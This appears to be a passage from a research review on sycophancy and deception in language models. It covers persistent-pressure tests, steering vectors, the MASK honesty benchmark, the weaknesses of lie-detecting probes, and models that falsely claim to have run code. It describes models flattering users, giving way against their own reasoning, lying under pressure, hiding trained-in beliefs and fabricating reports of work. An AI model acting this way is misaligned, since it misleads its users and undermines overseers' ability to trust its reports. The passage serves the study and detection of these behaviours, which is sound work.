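The experiment also helps explain why studies that compare training stages disagree. The same stage can strengthen or weaken the habit of giving way, depending on the data. In Tülu 3, whose developers drew preferred and rejected answers from a varied pool of models, DPO slightly lowered the rate of giving way. Yao and colleagues also found that Tülu 3 gave way most before DPO, while OLMo 2 gave way more with each stage.

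### Long arguments and the reasoning behind them

Many recent models withstand a single challenge, but persistence can still wear them down. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had Claude Sonnet 5 play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, choosing each argument in response to the previous reply. One set of 100 conversations began with a question that assumed something false, and another set of 100 with a request for advice based on a stereotype. A model "collapsed" if it asserted the false claim or stereotype as a general truth in its own voice. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each commercial model had collapsed:

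| Model | False claim, by turn 5 | False claim, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

In 2 to 8 percent of the conversations about false claims, the model never stated the correct fact, and these also count as collapses. In the other collapses, the model gave way to the user. Models resisted stereotypes better, perhaps because developers specifically train them not to endorse stereotypes, whereas few train them to defend an ordinary fact through a long argument.

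Tang and colleagues could read some models' reasoning, so they checked whether it still contained the correct position when the model collapsed. It did in 83 percent of the false-claim collapses for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in 50 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. For stereotypes, the share was between 65 and 89 percent. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user at turn 12. In its reasoning then, the model described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply.

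In that case the model evidently had the right answer and wrote the wrong one. The percentages are weaker evidence, because a model can mention the correct position in its reasoning even if it no longer favours it. In addition, another language model sorted the reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the simulated user, the judge and one of the models tested. A human who labelled 100 replies agreed with the judge on 88.

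The arguments that worked also suggest that giving way is a disposition. The models' positions weakened after 44 percent of emotional appeals, compared with 20 to 26 percent for other kinds of argument, although an emotional appeal contains no information about how traffic lights work. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so part of the difference may be due to timing.

### Is it reasonable to believe the user?

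People should sometimes change their minds when they hear a credible objection, and a language model has no answer key. A model that gives way may only be treating the user's claim as evidence, which is often right.

How far testimony should move a model depends on how reliable the source is. Suppose a question has four options, and a source is right with probability r and otherwise equally likely to name any of the three wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, its claim should push the model by:

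ln(3r / (1 − r))

A source that guesses at random is right 25 percent of the time and warrants a push of 0. One that is right half the time warrants 1.1, and one that is right 90 percent of the time warrants 3.3. The released Llama 3.1 8B typically had a lead of 5.9 in chat, and a source would have to be right more than 99 percent of the time to justify overturning it. Yet the model gave up nearly all of its firmest answers when a user said "I think the answer is B". These models are often overconfident, so a smaller lead might be more appropriate. Even then, a fixed amount of evidence should overturn loosely held answers far more often than firm ones.

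Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested the objection directly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They added a false claim to questions the models could answer and varied who made it. The models changed their answers far more often when the claim came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user. A source described as having a better record also influenced them more than one described as having a worse record. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

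The models were then told either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. If they were agreeing to win approval, they should have agreed less when the user couldn't see the answer. The user's claim had about the same effect in both conditions, and separate checks showed that the models understood who would see their answers. This is good evidence against deliberate flattery in these short exchanges, but it doesn't rule out a trained habit, which could persist when there is nobody to please.

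Shapira and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism. In Llama 3.1 8B, they chose 1,000 of the model's billions of weights using only examples of it giving way to a user, and set those weights to zero. On new questions, the rate of giving way fell from 57 to 38 percent. Scores on general tests stayed about the same, and zeroing 1,000 similar weights chosen at random had no effect. But the model also responded less to reliable sources that were right. When the model was initially wrong, these sources' correct claims raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.1 before the change and by only 2.9 after it.

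When the researchers chose weights using only claims from reliable sources, 30 to 39 percent matched the weights they had found for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy search with new examples gave matches of 70 to 85 percent, so the two behaviours share some of their weights but not all.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that when models give way on facts, they are updating but giving the user's word too much weight. Their results support this better than the view that the models' behaviour is reasonable, because models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from an unnamed third party. In Llama 3.1 8B, a user's bare assertion of a wrong answer moved the log-odds by 5.6, almost as much as the 6.5 for sources described as reliable. The weight a model gives to a user is itself a disposition, and training can change it. SPINE's traffic-light conversation is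 harder to explain as updating, because the model's reasoning still treated the user's claim as false.

This makes it risky to fix sycophancy by making a model stubborn. In a test where the suggested answer was right half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78 percent. But Opus 5 also adopted a credible source's answer only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5. Instructing models not to be sycophantic also made them follow both users and good sources less often.

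On Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded better to pressure, using the objection as a reason to check its answer. Under most kinds of polite pressure, the share of its replies that showed working rose from 15 percent to 70 percent or more, and at least 84 percent of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without any visible working, and when a user stated the opposite opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. Training Sonnet 4.6 never to change its mind would have removed a useful skill.

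## Steering agreement and praise separately

Sycophancy includes both giving in to users and praising them too much. A chatbot can correct a user's arithmetic and still call the user brilliant, or accept a false claim without praising the user. If one disposition causes both behaviours, reducing one should reduce the other. If not, a developer may train a model to stand by its answers and find that it still flatters users.

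### Separate directions for agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for separate directions for three behaviours. *Sycophantic agreement* means repeating a user's false claim, *genuine agreement* means repeating a true one, and *sycophantic praise* means giving the user exaggerated praise, whether or not the claim is true. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and answers 5, the reply contains both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

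The researchers used simple sums and facts, such as which country a city is in. They kept only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and varied the truth of the claim independently of the praise. For each behaviour, they computed a direction as the usual difference of mean activations.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, close to perpendicular, before rising somewhat in the last layers. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the claim is true, so their separation may partly reflect the model detecting a false statement.

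The steering experiments tested whether each direction also controls its target behaviour separately from the other two. The table gives the change in the target behaviour in percentage points, averaged across layers, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
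| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

This is good evidence that agreement and praise are separate. Steering towards sycophantic agreement had a small effect on how much the models flattered, and steering towards praise had a small effect on how often they accepted false claims, compared with the intended effect in each case.

The evidence for separating sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement is weaker. Because of how the researchers chose the questions, the unsteered model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. They steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single direction for agreeing with the user could produce the same results, because turning it up could only add agreement with false claims and turning it down could only remove agreement with true ones.

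A harder test avoids most of this problem. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with a user's misinformation in 49.8 percent of its answers to questions about popular misconceptions, which the researchers did not filter for knowledge. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours, while the ratio for the genuine direction was 2.9. Results in longer conversations were mixed. The sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction, but the two increased the number of reversals by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

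A less carefully made vector can reduce both kinds of agreement. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of a question in separate conversations, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. The model often agreed with both. Buchan then steered the model with the difference between its activations before disagreement and before agreement. Agreement fell by 89 percent on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, and by 14 percent on true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Before steering, the model had agreed with over 90 percent of the statements in each group.

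The two kinds of agreement occupied largely different parts of the activation space, but Buchan's vector overlapped equally with both. The model may simply have been more confident about the facts than about its opinions on cats and dogs, in which case equal steering would change fewer of its factual answers. A test that used only false claims would not have shown that the model agreed less often with true ones.

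### One vector for several behaviours

Steering with Anthropic's persona vector for sycophancy made models flatter users, and other researchers have reduced agreement using vectors made from examples that mix agreement and praise. These results are compatible with agreement and praise having separate directions. If agreement lies along (1, 0) and praise along (0, 1), a vector that averages examples of both might be (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it would reduce both. A model that agrees too readily but praises about the right amount would then praise too little.

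Agreement may need to be divided further. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared agreeing with a user's false claims with adopting a user's opinion. In Gemma-3-12B, the steering vectors for the two behaviors had a similarity of 0.84, and a vector for one worked about as well on the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11. The opinion vector could change Llama's rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual vector could change it by only 19.

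Steering Llama with two vectors, each with its own strength, reduced opinion sycophancy to 7 percent, compared with 14 percent for one combined vector. Factual sycophancy was 9 percent with two vectors and 11 percent with one. Some of this gain may come from having two strengths to adjust instead of one. Still, the number of separate dispositions behind sycophancy seems to depend on the model.

### Vectors borrowed from other roles

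A steering vector can reduce sycophancy even if it wasn't made from examples of sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took persona vectors for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate from a public library. Each vector was the difference between a model's activations when it played the role and when it answered normally. The researchers compared these with a vector made specifically to target sycophancy, using about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

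In the test, a user stated a philosophical view and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched that view. Before steering, Gemma 2 27B chose the matching answer 59.7 percent of the time and Qwen 3 32B chose it 84 percent. The table shows how steering changed the log-odds of the matching answer and, in brackets, the percentage of answers that matched.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
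|---|---|---|
| Made for sycophancy | −0.88 (−8.9) | −1.97 (−20.9) |
| Skeptic | −0.71 (−9.6) | −1.82 (−18.1) |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 (−8.7) | −2.27 (−16.6) |
| Judge | −0.56 (−9.3) | −1.70 (−4.4) |
| Average of ten random vectors | −0.15 (+3.0) | −0.76 (−1.6) |

Measured in log-odds, the three role vectors averaged 68 percent of the purpose-built vector's effect in Gemma and 98 percent in Qwen. The Gemma result is more convincing because random vectors also reduced agreement in Qwen, and their effects varied so much that the role vectors barely stood out. Kelkar and colleagues compared the roles only with an older kind of vector and did not test Anthropic's persona vector for sycophancy.

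The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built one, with similarities below 0.17. Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect because many parts of an activation can influence one answer. If a model's tendency to agree were the sum of two numbers in its activation, subtracting (1, 0) or (0, 1) would reduce it equally. So a vector can reduce agreement without being its source or even resembling it. It may change the role the model adopts, with less agreement as one result.

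A role's name is also a poor guide to what its vector does. Vectors for a peacekeeper, a pacifist and a collaborator did not reliably increase agreement. Steering towards a scientist or a contrarian reduced agreement in Gemma, but in Qwen only steering away from these roles did.

Emotions can affect sycophancy too. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made vectors for 171 emotion concepts from short stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that such vectors influenced how sycophantic the model was. *The Geometry of Yes*, a follow-up on Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, found that steering towards a mixture of happy, loving and proud increased sycophancy in both. Steering towards approval-seeking also increased it, raising Qwen's rate from about 20 to 80 percent. But when the researchers removed this vector's component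 along the positive-emotion direction, it no longer increased sycophancy. The results therefore did not support the explanation that warm models agree because they seek approval.

### A shared cause upstream

Different kinds of sycophancy can have separate directions and still share a cause earlier in the model's computation. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) proposed in *No Matter Who You Are* that one such cause is the model's recognition that it is addressing someone. They found sparse autoencoder features that responded to signs of an addressee, such as an instruction to reply to a user instead of continuing a text. Removing these features' directions from the model's weights usually made the model worse at working out who was speaking to whom.

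Turning up one of these features in the chatbot version of Gemma 2 9B raised the rate at which it abandoned correct answers from 75 to 85 percent. Its score for validating the feelings of people whom others had judged to be in the wrong rose from 0.50 to 0.81. Turning up the feature's opposite lowered both. Across all such tests, steering produced a clear change in the expected direction in 58 of 60 comparisons for the Gemma chatbot and 54 of 60 for a Llama chatbot. In the two base models, it did so in 0 of 32 and 4 of 32.

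Training can increase some kinds of sycophancy while reducing others, even when they share a cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open model families from pretraining through training on example answers. All three became more likely to echo users' opinions and more sycophantic in personal advice, but less likely to abandon a correct answer on mathematics or medicine. In Tülu 3, the rate of sycophancy in personal advice rose from 48 to 75 percent, while the rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 59 to 51 percent. Sun and colleagues' chatbots, by contrast, abandoned more correct answers than their base models did. Training also changes what a model knows and how firmly it holds its answers, which affects its tendency to abandon correct answers more directly than its tendency to flatter.

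### Less sycophantic but colder

Developers want a model that disagrees when it should without dismissing the user's feelings. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) scored these two qualities separately. A simulated user exchanged ten messages with each of eight current models, and another language model judged the conversations. In one example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and asks for help writing a complaint. A sycophantic model accepts the accusation because the user insists, while a cold one points out the lack of proof but ignores the user's frustration.

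Under an ordinary system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), the models failed between 26.2 percent (Grok 4.6) and 64.4 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. Seven models failed at most 5.5 percent of the 110 scenarios that tested whether they acknowledged the user's feelings and choices, but Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic model, failed 26.4 percent.

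A system prompt that told the models to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic. It also made them all fail more of the other scenarios, and the increase was statistically significant for five. The researchers then tested a third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, on four models. The table shows the percentage of scenarios that two of them failed.

| Model and prompt | Sycophancy failures | Failures to acknowledge the user properly |
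|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy | 7.4 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2 | at most 0.9 |

The accuracy prompt contained no facts about the users' situations, so the models must already have been able to avoid most of their sycophantic failures. By that test, the failures were trait-like. About half of the new failures, in which the models did not acknowledge the user, were severe, while 93 percent of the remaining sycophantic failures were mild.

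The exchange of one failure for another is what one would expect if the prompt moved a single disposition along a scale. Suppose a number from 0 to 10 sets how accommodating a model is, and three conversations have different limits:

| Conversation | Gives way above | Seems cold below |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 |

At a setting of 7, the model gives way in all three conversations, and at 1 it seems cold in all three. At 3 it handles only A well, and at 5.5 only B. No setting works for C, because it would have to be below 3 for the model to resist the user and above 5 for the model to seem kind. If agreement and warmth have separate settings, the model can handle all three conversations with agreement at 3 and warmth at 5. Subtracting a steering vector has the same limitation as the single setting, because it moves every activation along one line. *The Geometry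 of Yes* reports that suppressing positive emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher.

The third prompt cut sycophancy by about half or more in all four models without making them fail more of the other scenarios, which suggests that models can adjust agreement and warmth at least partly separately. But Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted this prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The accuracy prompt also asked for a neutral tone, which could explain some of the coldness even if the two dispositions aren't linked. That wording isn't the whole explanation, because in a smaller test, an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased failures in two of four models.

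### What counts as sycophancy

Whether a direction is "the" direction for sycophancy depends on what sycophancy means, and experts disagree about that. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 researchers in the field and related areas, and 94.3 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. Respondents also rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic).

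The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, on a scale where 1 means that the experts agree completely. The average of all 106 was much more reliable, because individual differences cancel out. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average over n raters is:

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.184 and n = 106, this gives 0.96, the figure Ye and colleagues report. The field as a whole therefore ranks the behaviours consistently, but two researchers picked at random may well label the same reply differently.

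Experts rated changing a right answer to a wrong one after a user objects as the most sycophantic behaviour. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, but language that merely conveys deference scored 0.21, close to neutral. Ratings of behaviour that favours a user's opinions differed little between open and selectively framed versions, but when the behaviour was directed at the user as a person, experts mostly recognised only the open kind as sycophantic.

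Research has concentrated on the clearest case, in which a model openly gives way on a checkable claim. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with this behaviour, 12 with open praise and 1 with subtler deference to a user's abilities or status. A model's ranking can reverse depending on which behaviour a test measures. Gemini was the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which challenges models' factual answers, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests personal advice.

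A steering vector depends on how the person who labelled the examples defined the behaviour. A vector built from examples of a model echoing people's opinions on philosophy represents that kind of echoing, and only further tests can show whether it also affects praise, giving way on facts, or agreement with true claims.

Even a narrowly defined behaviour may have no corresponding direction. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for one that would predict whether a model was about to abandon a correct answer. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-1.5B, they found a direction that ranked a case of giving way above a case of standing firm 81 percent of the time, but only 53 percent of the time on questions they had not used to find it. Guessing would give 50 percent. The pilot had only 52 examples, each with 1,536 numbers, and with so many numbers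 for so few examples, some direction will separate almost any two groups.

With more data, the best results on new questions were 58 percent for Qwen and 55 percent for Llama-3.2-1B, well below the 70 percent set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. The same method could find a direction when there was one, since it detected with perfect accuracy whether a user had objected at all.

Larger models may differ, but the timing of the measurement also matters. Aamir and Bin Adil read the activations before the model replied, whereas Baez and colleagues read them at the end of the reply, where their probes identified sycophancy with scores above 90 percent. It is easier to recognise that a finished reply gives in to the user than to predict that the next one will, and only the prediction is evidence of whether the model was already disposed to give in. Buchan measured before the reply,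 in a model with 8 billion parameters, and predicted agreement on new topics with a score of 81 percent, but that score covers agreement with true statements as well as sycophancy.

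## Deception and false reports of work done

*Deception* means stating something that the model itself represents as false, in a way that would mislead. A similar mismatch sometimes occurs when a model gives way to a user while its reasoning still contains the right answer. A missing fact can't cause deception. A model that never learned the US poverty rate may state a wrong figure, but nothing in its weights contradicts that figure. It could still deceive by falsely claiming to have looked the rate up.

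A model that deceives has, by definition, the knowledge to avoid deceiving, so deception meets one of the two conditions for a trait-like failure. Showing that a particular false statement is deception is harder, because it requires evidence of what the model believes.

### Measuring honesty separately from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) finds out what a model believes by asking it when it has no reason to lie. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns an easily checked statement, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent (it was 11.4 percent). A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state the opposite, for example in a press statement. Neutral prompts ask about the same statement three times, and for yes-or-no statements two more questions check related facts. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Another language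 model identifies the answer each reply commits to, and a program compares these answers.

| Answer to neutral questions | Statement under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 percent | Above 5 percent | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5 percent | Not above 5 percent | Yes | No |
| Not above 5 percent | Not above 5 percent | No | Yes |
| Not above 5 percent | Above 5 percent | No | No |

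The statement in the last row is true but counts as a lie because it contradicts the model's own belief. Evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief go into a separate category.

Among ten well-known models of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6 percent of examples, and Grok 2 lied most often, in 63 percent. No model was openly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. The automatic labels matched human labels on 86.4 percent of a sample. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in its earlier replies, its answers matched the labels 83.6 percent of the time.

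### Larger models and honesty

Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. Knowing more did not make the models more honest, which is what we would expect if lying is not a capability gap.

The negative figure is less reliable than the positive one. The honesty score is the share of examples on which a model does not lie, so a model scores higher if it evades or has no consistent belief, and smaller models have fewer consistent beliefs. Suppose a small model has a belief on 50 of 100 questions and lies on half of those. It tells 25 lies and scores 75. A large model has a belief on 90 of the questions and lies on 40 percent of those. It tells 36 lies and scores 64, even though it lies less often when it has a belief.

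Later results suggest instead that more capable models lie less. The blog post *smarter models lie less* compared MASK scores with three tests of ability, using 24 to 28 models for each. The correlations were 0.52 for ARC-AGI-1, 0.47 for LiveBench and 0.15 for Humanity's Last Exam, and only the last could plausibly be zero. *DeepSight* (2026) reports an average score of 0.40 for open models with up to 30 billion parameters and 0.47 for larger ones.

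Differences between developers and between model generations are much bigger than that. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning avoided lying 95 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning and 56 percent for an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), most models scored around 45 percent, but OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3 percent. Gaps this large between capable models probably come from post-training.

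A model can score high and still be evasive. Scale Labs reports that, across models, the model was evasive or had no belief in roughly 25 to 35 percent of cases. If that range applies to Claude Sonnet 4, the model stated its belief openly in only about 60 to 70 percent of cases.

### Steering towards and away from honesty

If lying under pressure is trait-like, changing a model's dispositions should change how often it lies. When Ren and colleagues instructed models to be honest and truthful, the honesty score rose by 12.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 points for Llama-2-13B. Training the models to shift their activations along an honesty direction raised it by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. Some of these gains may come from evasive answers, which the score does not penalize.

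Steering had a larger effect on a larger model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three steering methods raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6 percent to between 75.5 and 81.2 percent. The gains were largest when the model had learned the facts or had them in its prompt, and smaller on prompts likely to elicit made-up statistics.

The same model can also be steered towards deception. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, had it play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between its mean activations in the two kinds of role. They then gave it 27 role-play scenarios, each with an embarrassing fact and a reason to hide it. Steering towards the deceptive roles cut the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, where 1 means full disclosure. Steering along two random directions had no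 such effect.

Steering can therefore both increase and reduce deception, although the evidence for each comes from different vectors and tests. The second experiment was small, with one answer per scenario, and only an AI assistant read the answers. The steered answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the vector may have worked by changing the role the model was playing.

### How well probes catch lies

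Probes can separate lies from honest answers quite well on average and still be of little use as an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that used tools under pressure. Its probe for falsified reports ranked a deceptive run above an honest one 97.9 percent of the time. When the cutoff allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs, and with a false alarm rate of 1 percent it caught only 18.9 percent.

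If 1,000 of 100,000 runs are deceptive and both rates apply per run, the looser cutoff flags 568 deceptive runs and 1,980 honest ones. The stricter cutoff flags 189 deceptive runs and 990 honest ones. Most of the alarms are false in both cases.

The agents that deceived were Gemini models, but the researchers replayed their transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model's activations. The signal must therefore be something GLM-4.7-Flash could pick up from the transcripts, which is useful for auditing but provides little evidence about what the Gemini models represented at the time.

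Probes that do read the liar's own activations have a related problem with strict cutoffs. A widely used probe from Apollo Research was first reported to have a detection rate of at least 96 percent with 1 percent false alarms. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in how the probe's code set the cutoff, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2 percent.

Cooney and colleagues then asked whether detectors that work on lies a model is instructed to tell also work on lies it learned in training. They suspected that many models trained to lie in earlier studies no longer believed that what they said was false. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may just have learned a reflex. So they trained 13 new models and kept only replies where the written reasoning showed the belief the model was hiding. One model, trained to assume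 that its user was a woman, chose feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. When asked, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Lies told under instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
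| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, partly because the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the lie.

Training caused only part of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to produce the lie about gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored near chance, so they seem to miss this kind of lie in both cases. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training had changed something this probe relied on.

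### Lying, falsehood or role-play

A probe that separates a model's lies from its honest answers may be detecting something that merely accompanies lying. In most training examples for these probes, the model lies because an instruction or a role requires it. The probe could therefore learn to detect the instruction, the role, or a departure from the model's usual behaviour.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated these possibilities with 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an ordinary assistant. When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, most existing probes did well, but the prompt alone gave away which answers were false. The researchers then placed the true and false answers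 after the same character prompt.

They also built a test in which only the false answer followed the instructions. For example, when the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, its answer was either "(13)" or "[11]". The table shows the percentage of the time that four probes of Llama 3.3 70B ranked a true answer above a false one.

| Probe | Own prompts | Same character prompt | False answer obeys the instruction |
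|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 86 | 44 | 17 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 90 | 33 | 14 |
| DolusChat probe | 91 | 90 | 3 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' probe | 98 | 98 | 100 |

A score far below 50 means the probe usually ranks the false answer as truer. On the arithmetic test, the three older probes evidently responded to obedience more than to truth. The new probe did better because its training examples included questions where the instructions demanded a wrong answer, so obedient answers were not always true. That training gave it an advantage on the arithmetic test, but it included no examples like those in the test with characters.

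*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reported a similar result with a model that had learned to answer falsely because training rewarded it. Probes trained only on contexts where the model complied ranked true and false almost perfectly in reverse, but probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts ranked them perfectly. A probe's failure on a deceptive model is therefore poor evidence that the model has stopped representing the truth.

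Even a direction that tracks factual truth may miss a lie about what the model knows. The reply "I do not know the answer", for example, can be honest or deceptive. Al Zami and colleagues collected 190 replies with this wording from Llama-3.3-70B, all to questions on hazardous subjects. In 78 of them, the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer. Directions made from deceptive characters ranked a lie above an honest denial about 72 percent of the time, which is within the range that random directions reached. One direction made from characters who pretend not to know things flagged 88 percent of the lies in the full collection, but also 95 percent of the honest denials.

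The researchers then made a direction without using any lies. They took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denial after each, and took the difference between the two groups' mean activations. This *knowledge direction* ranked lies above honest denials 79 percent of the time, while nearly all random directions did so at most about 73 percent of the time. It also worked in Mistral, barely worked in Qwen, and did not work in Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the topic may account for some of the result.

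Language models may not represent deception along a single direction in their activations. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One general probe improved the score by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. The choice of training instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in probe performance.

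Role-play also raises doubts about the labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK prompt in which a secret service agent has reason to hide a security breach from the president. The model denied the breach, but added stage directions such as "I snap to attention". It may have treated the prompt as a writing exercise and, like an actor saying false lines, not been trying to fool anyone. Most of the models Smith and colleagues asked judged MASK's prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications.

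A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to make it drop the claim. This did not happen when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. A model that sincerely believes it is Qwen is mistaken, not lying, so a deception detector would be correct not to flag the claim.

### Reporting work that never happened

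When an agent cannot finish a task but reports that it did, the false report is a separate failure from the capability gap. Suppose a user asks a model to run a program, and the model claims to have run it despite having no means of running code. A tool for running code would close the capability gap. Even without the tool, the model could have said "I can't run code here." If the developer adds the tool, these false reports will stop, but the model may make another one when the tool breaks.

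Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run. This is rare enough that ordinary test prompts did not elicit it, and an earlier project needed a large automated search to find prompts that did. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, looked for this difference without using the trigger prompts. They trained the model on open examples of each behaviour, but restricted how much of it could change. They used an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed, and let training update only a random fraction p of it. They then compared the result with training the whole adapter:

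recovered score = (behaviour score after training a fraction p) / (behaviour score after training the whole adapter)

If training the whole adapter gave a behaviour score of 80 and training 5 percent of it gave 20, the recovered score would be 0.25. Training 5 percent of Qwen's adapter gave a recovered score of 0.64 for fabricated execution and 0.00 for both lashing out and recommending hard drugs. The fraction matters because training too little of the adapter teaches the model nothing, and training all of it teaches the model every behaviour.

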